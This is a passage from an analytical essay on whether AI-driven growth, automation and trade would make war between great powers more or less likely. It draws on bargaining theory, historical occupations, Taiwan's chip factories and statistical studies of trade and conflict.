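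MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that as people get richer, they place an ever higher value on avoiding catastrophic losses, even in proportion to their wealth. If relative risk aversion is constant, this is true only when the catastrophe takes a larger fraction of what they have. If defeat would take 80 per cent of a power's wealth however rich it was, getting richer would not make it more cautious. But if defeat would return a power to its original 50 units of wealth, it would have much more to lose once it had 5,000. Nuclear war might have this effect, because survivors in a ruined country would not be much better off for having been rich before it, but a limited war over a border province would not wipe out a power's earlier gains in this way.

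The last row assumes that wants can be fully satisfied. A power that already has all it can use gains nothing from victory, so even a small risk of defeat deters it. The assumption is plausible for food, but less so for computing power or for a government's desire to spread its ideology as far as it can.

The prospect of growth can also deter a power from fighting if war might prevent that growth. Suppose that peace will bring each side 5,000, and that one side is certain to win a war and take all 10,000, unless the fighting destroys the laboratories and chip factories on which growth depends and leaves the winner with its present 50. On the logarithmic scale, the stronger side should keep the peace if the chance of such destruction is above 13 per cent. If the expected growth is a thousandfold instead of a hundredfold, 9 per cent is enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument about the United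 States and China relies on a risk of this kind, and it survives the objection about logarithms. But the risk restrains a power only while most of the growth is still to come. Once the wealth exists and war would no longer destroy it, the threshold in the example returns to 70 per cent.

They also argue that a power should prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's resources to a 20 per cent chance of controlling all of them. This argument depends on dislike of risk and would apply equally in a poor world. On the logarithmic scale, a power should take the guaranteed 20 per cent unless the losers of the race would still keep more than about 13 per cent each. They point out that the winner would have no incentive to share afterwards, so the powers would have to commit to sharing before any of them knew who would win.

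### Things that growth cannot multiply

These examples treat the total as a single good that grows, but powers usually quarrel over particular things. If some islands are worth 10 to a power that has 50, winning them makes it a fifth richer. If it has 5,000 and the islands are still worth 10, winning them adds only 0.2 per cent, and it could lose far more in a war than before. This version of Drexler's argument works even with logarithmic value, and it fits his remark about the South China Sea, but it holds only if the islands stay worth 10. Cheap solar power and artificial food might keep down the value of the gas and fish around them. Cheap energy would not reduce their military value, which depends on what a rival could do from them, as the Finns understood when Stalin asked for Finnish islands in 1939.

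The economist Fred Hirsch called things of this kind positional goods. Tyssedal (2026), in *What is a positional good?*, takes Hirsch to have meant scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed. Tyssedal's University of Bergen profile gives pristine nature, urban housing, attractive jobs and high status as examples. When everyone gets richer, everyone can bid more for a house in the city centre, but the number of those houses doesn't increase.

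In *The Mirage of Abundance*, which PhilPeople lists as forthcoming in the *Journal of Social Philosophy*, Tyssedal draws on Hirsch's work on positional goods, which cannot be made abundant for everyone. He argues that AI therefore cannot end scarcity and bring social harmony that way, and he thinks earlier visions of abundance failed for the same reason. Conflicts of interest would continue, and so would the incentives to misuse powerful AI. Tyssedal writes about conflict within societies, but states also compete for positional goods. Only one power can rank first, and two governments cannot both rule Jerusalem or Taiwan. In 1982 Britain and Argentina fought over the Falkland Islands, which had little economic value for either.

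Persistent conflicts of interest do not make war inevitable. In the bargaining theory, two powers can want the same island indefinitely and still prefer some settlement to fighting. Tyssedal's argument therefore refutes the claim that abundance would leave nothing to fight over, but not the weaker claim that it would make war rarer.

Drexler's partial reply is that very unequal wealth could be compatible with high living standards for everyone, which should make people resent lower rank less. In the talk he imagined billionaires building starships while the world's poorest had only orbital spacecraft. But he admits that this does not help where people want power over other people. It also would not satisfy a government that believes its legitimacy depends on recovering a lost province.

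Abundance could even make some of these disputes harder to settle. Fearon's remedy for a prize that seems indivisible is to pay one side to give it up, which works only if that side wants more money. A poor state might sell its claim to an island, but a state whose material wants were fully satisfied would have no reason to. The assumption that most strengthened Drexler's argument, that wants are satisfied, also removes one of the usual ways to compromise over territory and status. Powers could still trade one positional good for another, such as one island for another.

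Growth might also create new things to fight over. The Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's output, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think that industry in space could one day become far larger than industry on Earth. A country that seized those resources first could turn a temporary lead into permanent dominance without fighting. They add that star systems may be easy to defend once settled, so the first division of them could be permanent. In that case, even though there would be enormous resources to share, a power that expected to lose the race for them would have a strong motive to stop its rival before the race was over. They suggest agreeing on rules for space well in advance, so that seizing everything would clearly be illegal and other countries would be more likely to intervene in time.

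### Relative gains and arms

A power may also care about its share of the total, either for its own sake or because the share determines whether it can defend itself. Scholars of international relations call this a concern with relative gains. If A and B each have 50 and both grow a hundredfold, they are still equally matched, and B still has to worry that A will get ahead. Growth therefore doesn't change the decision about whether to fight for a power that cares only about its share.

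Wealth also pays for weapons. If two powers each have wealth of 50 and spend 4 per cent of it on their armed forces, each spends 2. If their wealth grows to 5,000, the same percentage comes to 200, and neither is any safer from the other. Larger arsenals would make war more destructive, which could help deter it, unless machines did most of the fighting and leaders found the losses easier to accept. Growth could also ease Eisenhower's worry about paying for deterrence indefinitely, but only if the rival did not increase its own spending in proportion.

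Drexler argues that one actor's resources need not threaten another, because defence could become strong enough to protect weaker powers. He calls this claim central to his argument but says it needs further investigation. His argument therefore depends on a technical forecast about weapons as well as on abundance. He also assumes that the growth reaches everyone. If it reached one power years before the other, the balance between them would shift, creating the conditions in which preventive wars start.

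Some leaders have already partly shown how they respond to the expectation of great wealth. Rendall and colleagues report that in 2024 a commission advising the American Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. They also quote President Trump's remark, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" These people expect AI to bring large gains, and they talk about winning them. This is weak evidence, because talk of winning is common in politics, a race for AI is not a war, and they may be thinking mainly of military power. Still, Drexler hoped that leaders who understood what AI could bring would see the advantage of sharing it, but so far many of them seem to have concluded that they must get it first.

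### What wars have been about

Abundance could prevent many wars if most are about material gain, but the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow found that wars fought mainly for security or material interests were relatively rare (Lebow 2013). His data set, which he describes in E-International Relations' *Why Nations Fight*, covers every war between states from 1648 to the early twenty-first century that involved a great power or a rising power aspiring to become one. He sorted the motives of the states that started these wars into security, material advantage, standing, revenge and domestic politics. Standing, meaning a state's rank and the recognition that others give it, played a part in 62 of the 94 wars, according to Rorotoko's *Richard Ned Lebow* (2010).

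Standing was not a motive in the remaining 32 wars, about a third of the total. Some of those were about security, revenge or domestic politics, so even fewer were fought purely for material gain. If standing matters as much as Lebow thinks, most past wars were fought over something that economic growth cannot increase. *The Past and Future of War*, which presents the same research, describes rising powers seeking recognition and dominant powers seeking hegemony as the most aggressive states. One of its examples of a dominant power, Louis XIV's France, had ample resources by the standards of its time.

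Lebow's figures depend on his judgement of what rulers wanted. Rulers may cite honour when they want territory, or the reverse. Other scholars could assign the motives differently, and many who study war treat security as the main motive of states. Drexler takes an intermediate position. He believes that competition for land shaped war from its tribal beginnings, but accepts that religion, ethnicity and grievance have since become causes in their own right and would persist even if competition for resources vanished.

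Lebow (2010), in *Why Nations Fight*, also offers some historical support for the abundance argument. Before Adam Smith, he says, rulers thought the world's wealth was finite, so one state could gain only at another's expense. Once they learned that trade and machinery could increase the total, cooperation became attractive, and this "all but put an end to wars of material aggrandizement". This resembles Drexler's mechanism, in which the expectation of growth changes what leaders want. But if Lebow is right, the idea of growth has already prevented most of the wars it could prevent, and a further thousandfold expansion would prevent few more.

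By the usual estimates, the world economy is now roughly a hundred times larger than it was in 1820, the same growth as in the numerical example. Both world wars happened during this expansion, and the countries that fought them included the richest in the world. The wars are therefore evidence against any claim that greater wealth is enough to prevent war. Drexler could reply that nobody in 1914 or 1939 expected a hundredfold gain within a few years, so neither war tests his argument about a sudden leap.

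### Income and conflict between states

Statistical studies give more support to the idea that abundance reduces conflict. Gartzke (2007), in *The Capitalist Peace*, found that economic development, free markets and similar interests between states all go with fewer military disputes and wars. He argued that these factors also explain the peace among democracies, which other scholars attribute to democracy itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite this paper for their claim that rising incomes make war less likely. But development is only one of Gartzke's three factors, and AI could make two powers much richer without giving them free markets or similar interests.

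Ekmekci (2014), in *Democratic vs. Capitalist Peace*, tested the idea on pairs of developing countries, looking at militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. On average, the poorer country in a pair had an income of about $3,000 per person. Raising that by $3,150, roughly a doubling, made a dispute between the two countries almost 20 per cent less likely in a given year. The effect is substantial, but most militarised disputes never become wars, and he counted each year of a continuing dispute as if it were a new one. Drexler's thousandfold growth would be about ten doublings, far beyond anything in such data.

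Rich countries might fight less because they are hard to conquer and exploit, or because they no longer want other countries' land. *Prosperous Pacifists* separates these explanations by comparing possible attackers with their possible targets in territorial conflicts. Its results point to the attacker's development, which supports Drexler's argument better than evidence about targets would. But rich states also differ from poor ones in their governments, trade and allies, among other things, so it is hard to be sure that wealth is responsible.

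States may not become steadily more peaceful as they grow richer, either. Between 1870 and 1992, states at an intermediate level of development were the most likely to start and take part in militarised conflicts. One plausible reason is that growth gives a poor state the means to fight before it removes the motive. If AI made poor countries richer, some might therefore become more dangerous for a while, though very fast growth could shorten this stage.

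The best test of the abundance argument would compare disputes over things that AI makes plentiful with disputes over things it cannot multiply. If AI made energy and food much cheaper, armed incidents over gas fields and fishing grounds should become rarer, while incidents over strategic straits, holy places and lost provinces should continue much as before. If both kinds fell together, something other than abundance would probably be responsible. The South China Sea would be a good test case because the claimants want its fish and gas as well as its military positions. If the fish and gas lost most of their value but coast guards kept ramming each other's ships, that would suggest scarcity was not sustaining the dispute.

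## Would AI make conquest profitable again?

AI could make countries richer and their wealth easier to seize. The abundance that some writers expect to prevent war would then give an attacker more to gain from starting one. Norman Angell argued before the First World War that a conqueror could not profit from a rich province. Many later scholars agreed, but for different reasons: they thought an advanced economy depends on people who can leave or refuse to work for an invader. If machines did that work instead, countries would lose part of this protection.

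### What occupiers have taken

The political scientist Peter Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, challenged the view that a modern nation always becomes a quagmire for its occupier, in which strikes, sabotage and armed resistance cost more than the occupier can collect. He examined five cases:

- Germany in Belgium and Luxembourg, 1914–1918
- France and Belgium in the Ruhr and Rhineland, 1923–1924
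- the Japanese empire, 1910–1945
- Germany in Western Europe, 1940–1944
- the Soviet Union in Eastern Europe, 1945–1989

He found that a ruthless enough occupier could suppress resistance and make the population work for it. He blamed a lack of ruthlessness for how little Germany gained from Belgium in the First World War, and France from its first months in the Ruhr. He estimated that a resentful vassal is worth about half as much as a committed ally. A power that can devote 40 per cent of its own output to a war, for example, should be able to get about 20 per cent of a conquered country's output.

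France contributed more to Germany's war than any other occupied country. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) puts its payments at 37 per cent of GDP in both 1941 and 1942, and 55 per cent in 1943. The total was equal to 111 per cent of France's 1939 GDP. The yearly shares are probably too high, because the GDP figures miss a large black market. Germany demanded 400 million francs a day, supposedly to cover the costs of the occupation but far more than those costs, and spent the money on French goods. A French finance inspector later wrote that the Germans had always paid properly, but "with the money that they stole from us". The French government at Vichy had to raise the money through taxes, borrowing and printing in roughly equal parts, which kept Germany's own costs low.

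Scherner and White's *Paying for Hitler's War* reports that foreign countries covered between a quarter and a third of Germany's war costs. France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output, while Denmark, for political reasons, delivered only about a tenth. By 1943 half of the French workforce was working for the German war effort.

These figures do not show that the wars were profitable, because Liberman left out the cost of the fighting and anything other states did in response. He wanted to know only whether an occupied economy yields more than it costs to control. Alex Danchev, a professor of international relations, objected in *Vassals can be good for you* (Times Higher Education, 1996) that this definition of profit was too narrow. Germany's invasion of Belgium in 1914 brought Britain into the war, and Japan's expansion led to war with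 the United States. Liberman accepted that such reactions make most expansion unprofitable.

Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, pointed out that Liberman studied only countries that an invader had managed to conquer and exploit. A nation that gives up quickly on the battlefield may also be easier to rule afterwards, so Nazi rule over France reveals little about how Britain would have behaved under occupation. Brooks also doubted that the Soviet empire, Liberman's only case from after the Second World War, had been profitable. The Soviet Union took a great deal from East Germany just after 1945, but one estimate put the cost of Eastern Europe at about 2 per cent of Soviet national product in 1980. In 1988 the Soviet premier was shocked by a report that subsidies to the region came to $17 billion a year.

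### Why an advanced economy might be a poor prize

Richard Rosecrance, another political scientist, argued that conquest lost much of its value as wealth shifted from land to people. Unlike land, an engineer can flee an invader and take her knowledge with her. Brooks thought this argument was weak by itself, since a fast and ruthless invader can close the borders before many people escape. But he thought a knowledge-based economy would disappoint a conqueror even if everyone stayed and nobody rebelled.

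The conqueror could not ship most of the wealth home, as earlier armies did with grain and machinery, because it would be in people's heads. Many modern machines are worth little without the workers who know how to run them. Innovation would also suffer. New products need investors, and a conqueror cannot credibly promise not to confiscate their profits, since no court or electorate in the conquered country restrains it. It also cannot easily tell whether a researcher is thinking about a problem or pretending to, as it can tell whether a labourer is digging. It would therefore have to supervise researchers closely, which tends to reduce innovation.

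Global production makes the prize smaller still. In Brooks's example, an invader could once capture nearly everything needed to make a car. Now it might get only a transmission factory, while the engines and body panels come from other countries. It could sell the transmissions, but car makers would soon look for a safer supplier and stop investing in the captured plant, which would become obsolete. Companies in different countries also develop technology together, so a conqueror might capture a partner that knows only part of the design. In information technology and biotechnology, one study counted about 6.5 new joint development agreements a year in the early 1970s and 271 a year in 1984–1987. Money can leave even faster than people. When Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, its forces searched the banks' computers and found that the deposits had already gone abroad.

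Brooks reached these conclusions mostly by deduction, and he claimed only that the arguments were strong together, not that any one was decisive. Nobody has ever conquered an economy of the kind he described.

### What automation would change

Several of Brooks's arguments depend on human workers. If AI could run a captured factory, the occupier would not need its workers and could ship the machines home without them. Strikes would also be much less effective. Germany had to keep French workers alive and fairly cooperative because it needed their labour. An occupier with automated mines and power stations could expel or neglect the population and lose little output.

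Automation might also reduce the loss of innovation. An occupier that owned AI systems that could do research would not need to attract private investors or persuade scientists to do their best. But the defender could have trained those systems to work badly for an invader or to leak what they learned, and this might be harder to detect than sabotage by a human researcher. It would be safer to erase the captured systems and run the occupier's own AI on the captured chips, but then the occupier would gain only hardware and electricity.

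Surveillance is likely to become cheaper too. Stephen Van Evera, a specialist on the causes of war, argued in 1990 that an occupier could not police an advanced society without banning the computers, photocopiers and foreign publications on which its economy depended. Liberman replied that cameras, microphones and data banks help the police as well as the resistance. At the time, people still had to listen to the recordings. East Germany, with about 16 million inhabitants, had some 91,000 full-time secret police staff in 1989 and an even larger number of informers. With AI that can transcribe every call and pick out the suspicious ones, an occupier would need far fewer people. But the resistance would have AI as well, and a small group with drones could do a lot of damage to plants with few guards, so the occupation as a whole might not become cheaper.

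The physical assets of an AI economy also have weaknesses. Data centres need power and cooling, so an attacker can shut one down by destroying the transformers outside. Manufacturers can design equipment to be disabled remotely. The defender can send copies of its AI models to an ally, then delete its own in minutes. A factory that runs without workers may still need foreign spare parts and software updates, as Brooks's transmission plant would. A lack of imports limited what Germany could get from Western Europe. Liberman attributed the economic decline there to shortages of raw materials, not to resistance.

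A power might also get what it wants without invading, since spies can copy an AI model or a chip design while the owner keeps the original. This makes conquest a poor way to acquire knowledge, but power stations and other physical capital can't be copied this way. Physical capital would be most tempting to seize during a race, when it takes years to build and a few months' lead seems to matter a great deal. If robots later made factories quick and cheap to build, captured factories would be worth less, and the things worth taking would be those that robots need but cannot make, such as ore, land and good sites for generating power. Rosecrance's argument would then imply that conquest is more profitable, since wealth would again lie largely in things that owners cannot move out of an invader's reach.

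### A worked example

The figures in this table are invented. They show how the result for one year depends on what survives the war, how much of it the occupier can take, and what the occupation costs. The attacker is certain to win in every case.

| | Today | Automated economy | Automated, but the defender wrecks 70% of the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly output before the war | 100 | 100 | 100 |
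| Share that survives | 50% | 90% | 30% |
| Share of the surviving output that the occupier can take | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| Amount taken | 20 | 72 | 24 |
| Cost of occupation | 25 | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of the war | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Result | −35 | +32 | −16 |

In this example, no single change makes conquest profitable. If 90 per cent of today's economy survived but nothing else changed, the attacker would take 36 and still lose 19. If it could take 80 per cent of what survived, but only half the economy did, it would lose 15. If only the cost of occupation changed, falling to 10, it would lose 20. With both better survival and the larger take, the attacker would gain 17, even if occupation cost as much as it does today. Cheap surveillance helps the attacker much less than the ability to capture plants intact and run them without their workers.

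The table sets the whole cost of the war against a single year's yield. If the attacker pays 30 once and then stays, the wrecked economy still yields 24 a year for an occupation that costs 10, so the conquest pays for itself in the third year. The defender would have to wreck seven-eighths of the plant and prevent repairs to make the conquest unprofitable however long the occupier stays. With today's figures, the loss grows every year because the occupation costs more than it brings in. If Brooks is right, the Soviet Union was in roughly this position in Eastern Europe.

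Profitable conquest would not necessarily lead to war, because in the bargaining theory the defender can offer a deal. With the automated economy in the table, the attacker gains 32 from conquest and the defender keeps only 18 of its 100, so both would be better off if the defender paid 40 in tribute. Making conquest profitable might therefore lead to extortion more often than to invasion. But tribute would also strengthen the attacker, which creates a commitment problem, and the defender might prefer to fight while it still could.

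The threat to wreck the plant raises a problem of private information, because proving that it would work might show the attacker how to prevent it. The attacker may also doubt that a defeated government would destroy equipment that supplies its own people with food and power. If the attacker wrongly thinks the threat is a bluff, it will invade expecting to gain 32 and lose 16 instead.

### Taiwan's chip factories

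The asset cited most often in this discussion is Taiwan's advanced chip factories, which by common estimates made about 90% of the world's most advanced chips in the early 2020s. Most of these factories belong to TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company. Whoever controlled them could in theory decide who gets the hardware AI runs on.

In practice, an invader would probably capture very little that worked. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would leave the plants inoperable because they depend on constant contact with suppliers of materials, spare parts and software in Europe, Japan and the United States. ASML, a Dutch company, makes all of the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits onto the chips. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could disable these machines remotely. Taiwan also imports nearly all its energy. The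 factories are an extreme version of Brooks's transmission plant, and their engineers' experience would be hard to replace.

AI could weaken the last of these protections. A system that had learned from a plant's records might diagnose faults and adjust the machines without the original staff. But the plant would still need Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals. China could learn to make these itself, and American export controls have given it a strong reason to do so. But a country that could supply such a factory could probably also build one, and would have less need to capture Taiwan's.

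Jared McKinney and Peter Harris, two American scholars, proposed in 2021 that Taiwan should threaten to destroy its chip plants if China invaded. The proposal assumes that China wants the chips, but Beijing claimed Taiwan for decades before TSMC opened in 1987, and would presumably still claim it if the plants moved to Arizona. China might also not believe the threat. In 2023, when an American congressman mentioned blowing up the plants, Taiwan's defence minister said that his forces would not tolerate it.

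An attacker could have a motive for war even if it could not use Taiwan's chip factories afterwards. If its rival depended more on Taiwan's chips, a war that destroyed the factories would set the rival back further. The worked example counts such a war as a pure loss, but a power that cares mainly about its position in an AI race might see it as a gain. Making the factories impossible to capture would not remove this motive. Building similar factories elsewhere would reduce it, but might also weaken other countries' interest in defending Taiwan.

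### Conquest since 1945

States have kept seizing territory since the Second World War, but usually in small pieces. *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman, 2020) used new data on conquest attempts and found that attempts to take whole states became rarer, while attempts to take parts of states remained much more common than earlier studies had reported. Before 1945, a challenger often started a war and then occupied a large area. Since then, challengers have more often seized a small area first and then tried to avoid war. They have increasingly chosen places with few inhabitants and no garrison, where the other side was less likely to fight back. Altman's book *Taking Territory* makes a similar case, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026).

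Profit does not seem to explain these seizures. In *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, Altman and Lee (2022) found that neither the material value of the land nor the ethnic identity of its inhabitants explains much about them. They suggest that the people responsible often want to be seen taking territory, and that officers may do it to advance their careers. If so, most seizures of this kind would be little affected if AI changed the value of land. But nearly all the evidence comes from a period when conquering an advanced economy probably did not pay, so it cannot show how states would behave if it did. Automation might also create more of the sparsely inhabited targets that challengers have preferred, such as remote mines and solar farms that run themselves. Unlike most of the islands and border posts that states have seized, these would be worth something.

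Scholars disagree about why large conquests declined. *The Return of Conquest?* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2022) credits an international norm against taking territory by force. Altman thinks most of the evidence for the norm's influence does not hold up against his data. In his view, states have avoided aggression that is likely to cause a war, not changes to borders as such. If fear of war has been the main restraint, AI would make conquest worthwhile only if cheaper occupation and more valuable territory outweighed the damage from war, which between nuclear powers could exceed any possible gain. If the norm has mattered more, the outcome in Ukraine may affect the likelihood of future conquest more than automation does. *Conquest Is Back* (RealClearWorld, 2025) warns that other powers may be tempted to seize territory if Russia keeps Ukrainian land, especially with international recognition.

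The available evidence suggests that Russia's returns from that land have been small compared with the cost. NASA Harvest, the American space agency's food security programme, estimated that Russia gathered almost 6 million tonnes of wheat in occupied areas in 2022, worth about $1 billion. Russia's military spending that year was more than $80 billion. The siege of Mariupol wrecked the city's two large steelworks before Russia could use them. Russian troops captured the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station, the largest in Europe, without destroying it, but it stopped supplying electricity in September 2022 and had not restarted three years later. It is close to the front line and lost its main source of cooling water when the Kakhovka dam broke in 2023. An automated plant in the same place would have had the same problems.

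Crimea is a better test of what happens when an economy survives conquest, because Russia took it in 2014 with hardly any fighting. Russia gained offshore gas fields and other energy assets, and in 2023 an arbitration tribunal in The Hague awarded Ukraine's state energy company $5 billion for its losses. But Ukraine cut off the canal that supplied most of Crimea's fresh water, and Western countries imposed sanctions. For years Moscow paid more than half of the regional budget, and it spent nearly $4 billion on a bridge to Russia. This doesn't prove that Russia regards the conquest as a mistake, since its leaders have justified it by history and security, not by profit.

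### Signs that conquest was paying again

The most direct evidence that conquest had become profitable would be an occupied region sending the occupier more money than the occupier spends on policing and rebuilding it. In Crimea today, the known transfers go from Moscow to the region. A few profitable mines would not be enough evidence, because the occupier could still be losing money on the region as a whole.

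Output would also be informative if the local workforce had fled. If a captured power station or chip plant returned to its old production within months under remote or automated control, one of Brooks's main arguments would have failed. If such plants stood idle because they lacked parts, software or cooling water, dependence on suppliers would still be protecting them. The main indicator of how hard the territory is to control is the number of soldiers and police per thousand inhabitants. A fall in that number would be weak evidence of easier control if most of the inhabitants had left or sabotage had increased.

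Some signs of a return to conquest for profit might appear before a war. An army that expects to profit from factories will try to capture them undamaged, so it might train special units to seize data centres and power stations and plan to spare the electricity grid. Governments that fear this might station troops at such sites, store copies of their AI models abroad, and require manufacturers to install remote shut-off switches. These precautions would show only what governments fear, and their fears may be mistaken. A change in Altman's pattern would be stronger evidence. If states that had previously taken empty places began to take defended ones with power stations, mines or computing capacity, and kept them despite the risk of war, the value of those places would probably have become part of the reason.

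## Would trade between AI powers keep the peace?

An attacker that could run captured factories at a profit might still be worse off after going to war, if the war ended its trade with the country it attacked. Cobden and Friedman both relied on versions of this argument. Economic ties could prevent war in two ways, and AI would probably affect them differently.

### Lost trade and visible costs

The simpler mechanism is that the two sides lose their trade if they fight. In the basic example, trade worth 10 to each side widens the bargaining range from 50–75 to 40–85. This is enough to prevent the war caused by B's hidden advantage, where the two sides together demanded 105 from a territory worth 100. With trade to lose, A would accept 40 and B would accept 45, so a peaceful split can give both enough.

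The extra room helps less if one side uses it to demand more. Suppose A would lose 20 in trade from a war and B would lose nothing. The range is still 45 wide, but it now runs from 30 to 75. Because A has more to lose, B may demand a larger share, leaving A as close to its limit as before. Monteiro and Debs note in *An Economic Theory of War* (2018) that if trade gives one side more to lose from fighting, its enemy may be more willing to escalate. Trade could then raise or lower the overall risk of war.

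Economic ties can also let a government show how much it cares about a dispute without fighting. Gartzke and others argue that when a government with an open economy threatens war, investors move their money elsewhere, so the threat has an immediate and public cost. Suppose B wants an extra 30 per cent of the territory, and A does not know whether B values the whole of it at 100 or at 40. The concession is worth 30 to a B that cares a lot and 12 to one that cares less. If a threat would drive away investment worth 20, only a B that cares a lot would make it, so A would learn how much B cares. This works less well when A is unsure how strong B is. A weak B that values the territory at 100 would also gain 30 from a successful bluff, so it too might accept losing the 20.

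In April 2025, President Trump paused most of his new tariffs for 90 days after investors sold American government bonds heavily. Although the dispute was about trade, it gave other governments some idea of how much market damage he would tolerate. A government that controls its banks and limits capital flows can avoid part of this damage, but other governments then learn less about its resolve from its threats.

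### Trade that may end anyway

Trade restrains a government only if the government expects it to continue in peacetime. If A and B both expect their trade to end even without war, they have no trade to lose by fighting, and the range shrinks back to 50–75. If both see a 50% chance that trade will end in peacetime, each expects to lose 5 in trade by fighting, and the range is 45–80.

In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), the political scientist Dale Copeland proposed a theory to settle an old dispute over trade and war. *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, a review essay by Jack Snyder, describes the two sides. Liberals think that dependence on trade promotes peace by making war more costly. Realists think that it makes a state vulnerable, and that the state may respond by seizing the resources and markets it needs. Copeland thought that either could be right. According to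 an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on the book, he argued that the outcome depends on what a state expects of future trade and investment.

On this theory, dependence can be more dangerous than no trade. Suppose B is about to cut off supplies worth 10 to A, and A would regain them by winning a war. A has a 0.6 chance of winning, so the supplies add 6 to the value of fighting. The range shrinks to 56–75, narrower than if the two had never traded.

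Japan in 1941 is the standard case. It bought about 80 per cent of its oil from the United States, which cut off supplies that summer. Japan went to war in December, partly to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. But Washington imposed the embargo because Japanese troops had moved into southern Indochina, so the embargo may only have hastened a war that Japan's expansion was already making likely. Monteiro and Debs also object that Copeland does not trace expectations about trade to objective features of the international system. Without such a link, a historian could find pessimism before every war and optimism during every long peace.

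### What the statistics show

Researchers who agree on the theory still disagree about the numbers. In *Causes of Peace*, Oneal and Russett (2001) examined the years 1885–1992 and concluded that economic interdependence is one of the things that keep states from fighting. In their book *Triangulating Peace*, from the same year, they estimated that when the less dependent state in a pair became one standard deviation more dependent, a large increase, the yearly risk of a militarised dispute fell by more than 40 per cent.

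Barbieri (1996), in *Economic Interdependence*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion for 1870–1938. Her sample of 14,341 dyad-years (one pair of states in one year) included 270 militarised disputes and 14 wars. Pairs with extensive economic ties had more disputes, while trade seemed to have little influence on wars. But with so few wars in the sample, she could have missed even a fairly large effect on them.

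Oneal and Russett disagree with Barbieri partly because they measured dependence differently. Oneal and Russett divided the trade between two countries by GDP, whereas Barbieri divided it by each country's total trade. Suppose two countries' trade with each other equals 2 per cent of each one's GDP. If each country's total trade equals 4 per cent of its GDP, each accounts for half of the other's trade, and Barbieri's method treats them as highly interdependent. If total trade equals 40 per cent of GDP, the share is only 5 per cent. Oneal and Russett's method treats the two cases alike. Two poor neighbours that trade with hardly anyone else can therefore look very interdependent in Barbieri's data, although neither would lose much if their trade stopped.

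A country's trade with the rest of the world may also affect whether it fights. In *Make Trade Not War?*, Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008) studied military conflicts between 1950 and 2000 and found that countries that traded more with each other were less likely to let a dispute escalate, but countries more open to world trade in general were more likely to fight. For countries close to each other, they called the effect of trade "surprisingly large". A country with many other suppliers and customers depends less on any one of them. In the example, if A and B could replace most of their trade with each other by trading elsewhere, each would lose only 3 from war instead of 10, and the range would run from 47 to 78, only slightly wider than with no trade.

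Countries that expect to fight may trade less beforehand, which would make trade seem to prevent more conflict than it does. Martin and colleagues tried to correct for this with instrumental variables, influences on trade that should affect conflict only by changing trade. It is hard to be certain that any influence meets this condition.

Gartzke's "The Capitalist Peace", which covers the decades after 1950, gives more weight to open capital markets than to the amount of trade. This fits the signalling mechanism better than the forfeited-trade one. In a 2005 report for the Fraser Institute, a Canadian think tank, he estimated that economic freedom was about 50 times as effective as democracy in reducing violent conflict. We can learn little from that ratio about how much economic freedom reduces conflict, because he found that democracy had almost no effect, and dividing even a small effect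 by a number close to zero gives a large ratio.

Together, these studies suggest that trade lowers the risk of armed clashes between two countries that would struggle to replace each other as trading partners. They provide much less evidence about wars between great powers, which are too rare for this kind of analysis. The First World War began between countries that traded heavily with each other.

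### How AI could change what trade is worth

The World Trade Organization estimated in 2025 that AI might raise world trade by more than a third by 2040, through lower trading costs and higher productivity. There is some direct evidence that AI lowers trading costs. Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu found that exports through eBay rose by more than a tenth when the site introduced better machine translation. Countries can also sell AI services, and a country that rents its models or data centres to foreigners gains customers it would lose in a war.

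Automation could weaken any effect trade has on peace by reducing trade itself. A lot of trade exists because labour is cheaper in some countries than in others. If machines did the work everywhere at similar cost, one of the main reasons for trade would disappear, though countries would still trade because they have different minerals, energy and expertise, and because large specialised plants are efficient. Industrial robots have not had this effect so far. Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers found that industries in rich countries that adopted more robots bought more from poorer countries, since they produced more and needed more parts. That could change if machines could make the parts as cheaply at home.

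Trade figures might not show the change. Suppose A buys parts from B for 60 that it could make at home for 70, so the trade is worth 10 to A. If automation lowers the cost at home to 62, A may keep buying the same parts at the same price, but the trade is now worth only 2. If the same happens to B, the bargaining range shrinks from 40–85 to 48–77, even though the amount of trade is the same.

Cheaper self-sufficiency would not always make war more likely. In the example, a self-sufficient A has a range of 50–75, which is narrower than the 40–85 when both sides expect trade to last, but wider than the 56–75 when a supplier is about to cut A off. A Japan with cheap synthetic fuel would have had less reason to attack in 1941. Automation is therefore most harmful to peace where trade was secure, and may help where the two sides already expected an embargo.

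Becoming self-sufficient could still be dangerous. New mines and factories take years to build, and a rival that sees its leverage disappearing during that time has a reason to use it before it is gone. A state that no longer needed foreign money or customers would also find it harder to show resolve by risking their loss.

### Dependence on a few suppliers

An automated economy may need fewer foreign workers but more chips, and few countries can supply the chips, the machines that make them or some of the minerals in them. Taiwan supplies chips, the Netherlands supplies the machines and China supplies minerals. In 2024 China supplied 99 per cent of the world's gallium, a metal used in some semiconductors, according to American government figures in Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S*.

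In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman introduced the term "weaponised interdependence" for using control of a trade or network chokepoint to coerce others. They argued that global networks tend to form around a few hubs, because newcomers gain most by joining where everyone else already is. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut a rival out (the "chokepoint effect"). Both happened at SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. American officials obtained its records after the attacks of September 2001 to trace terrorist money, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under European sanctions that Washington had pressed for.

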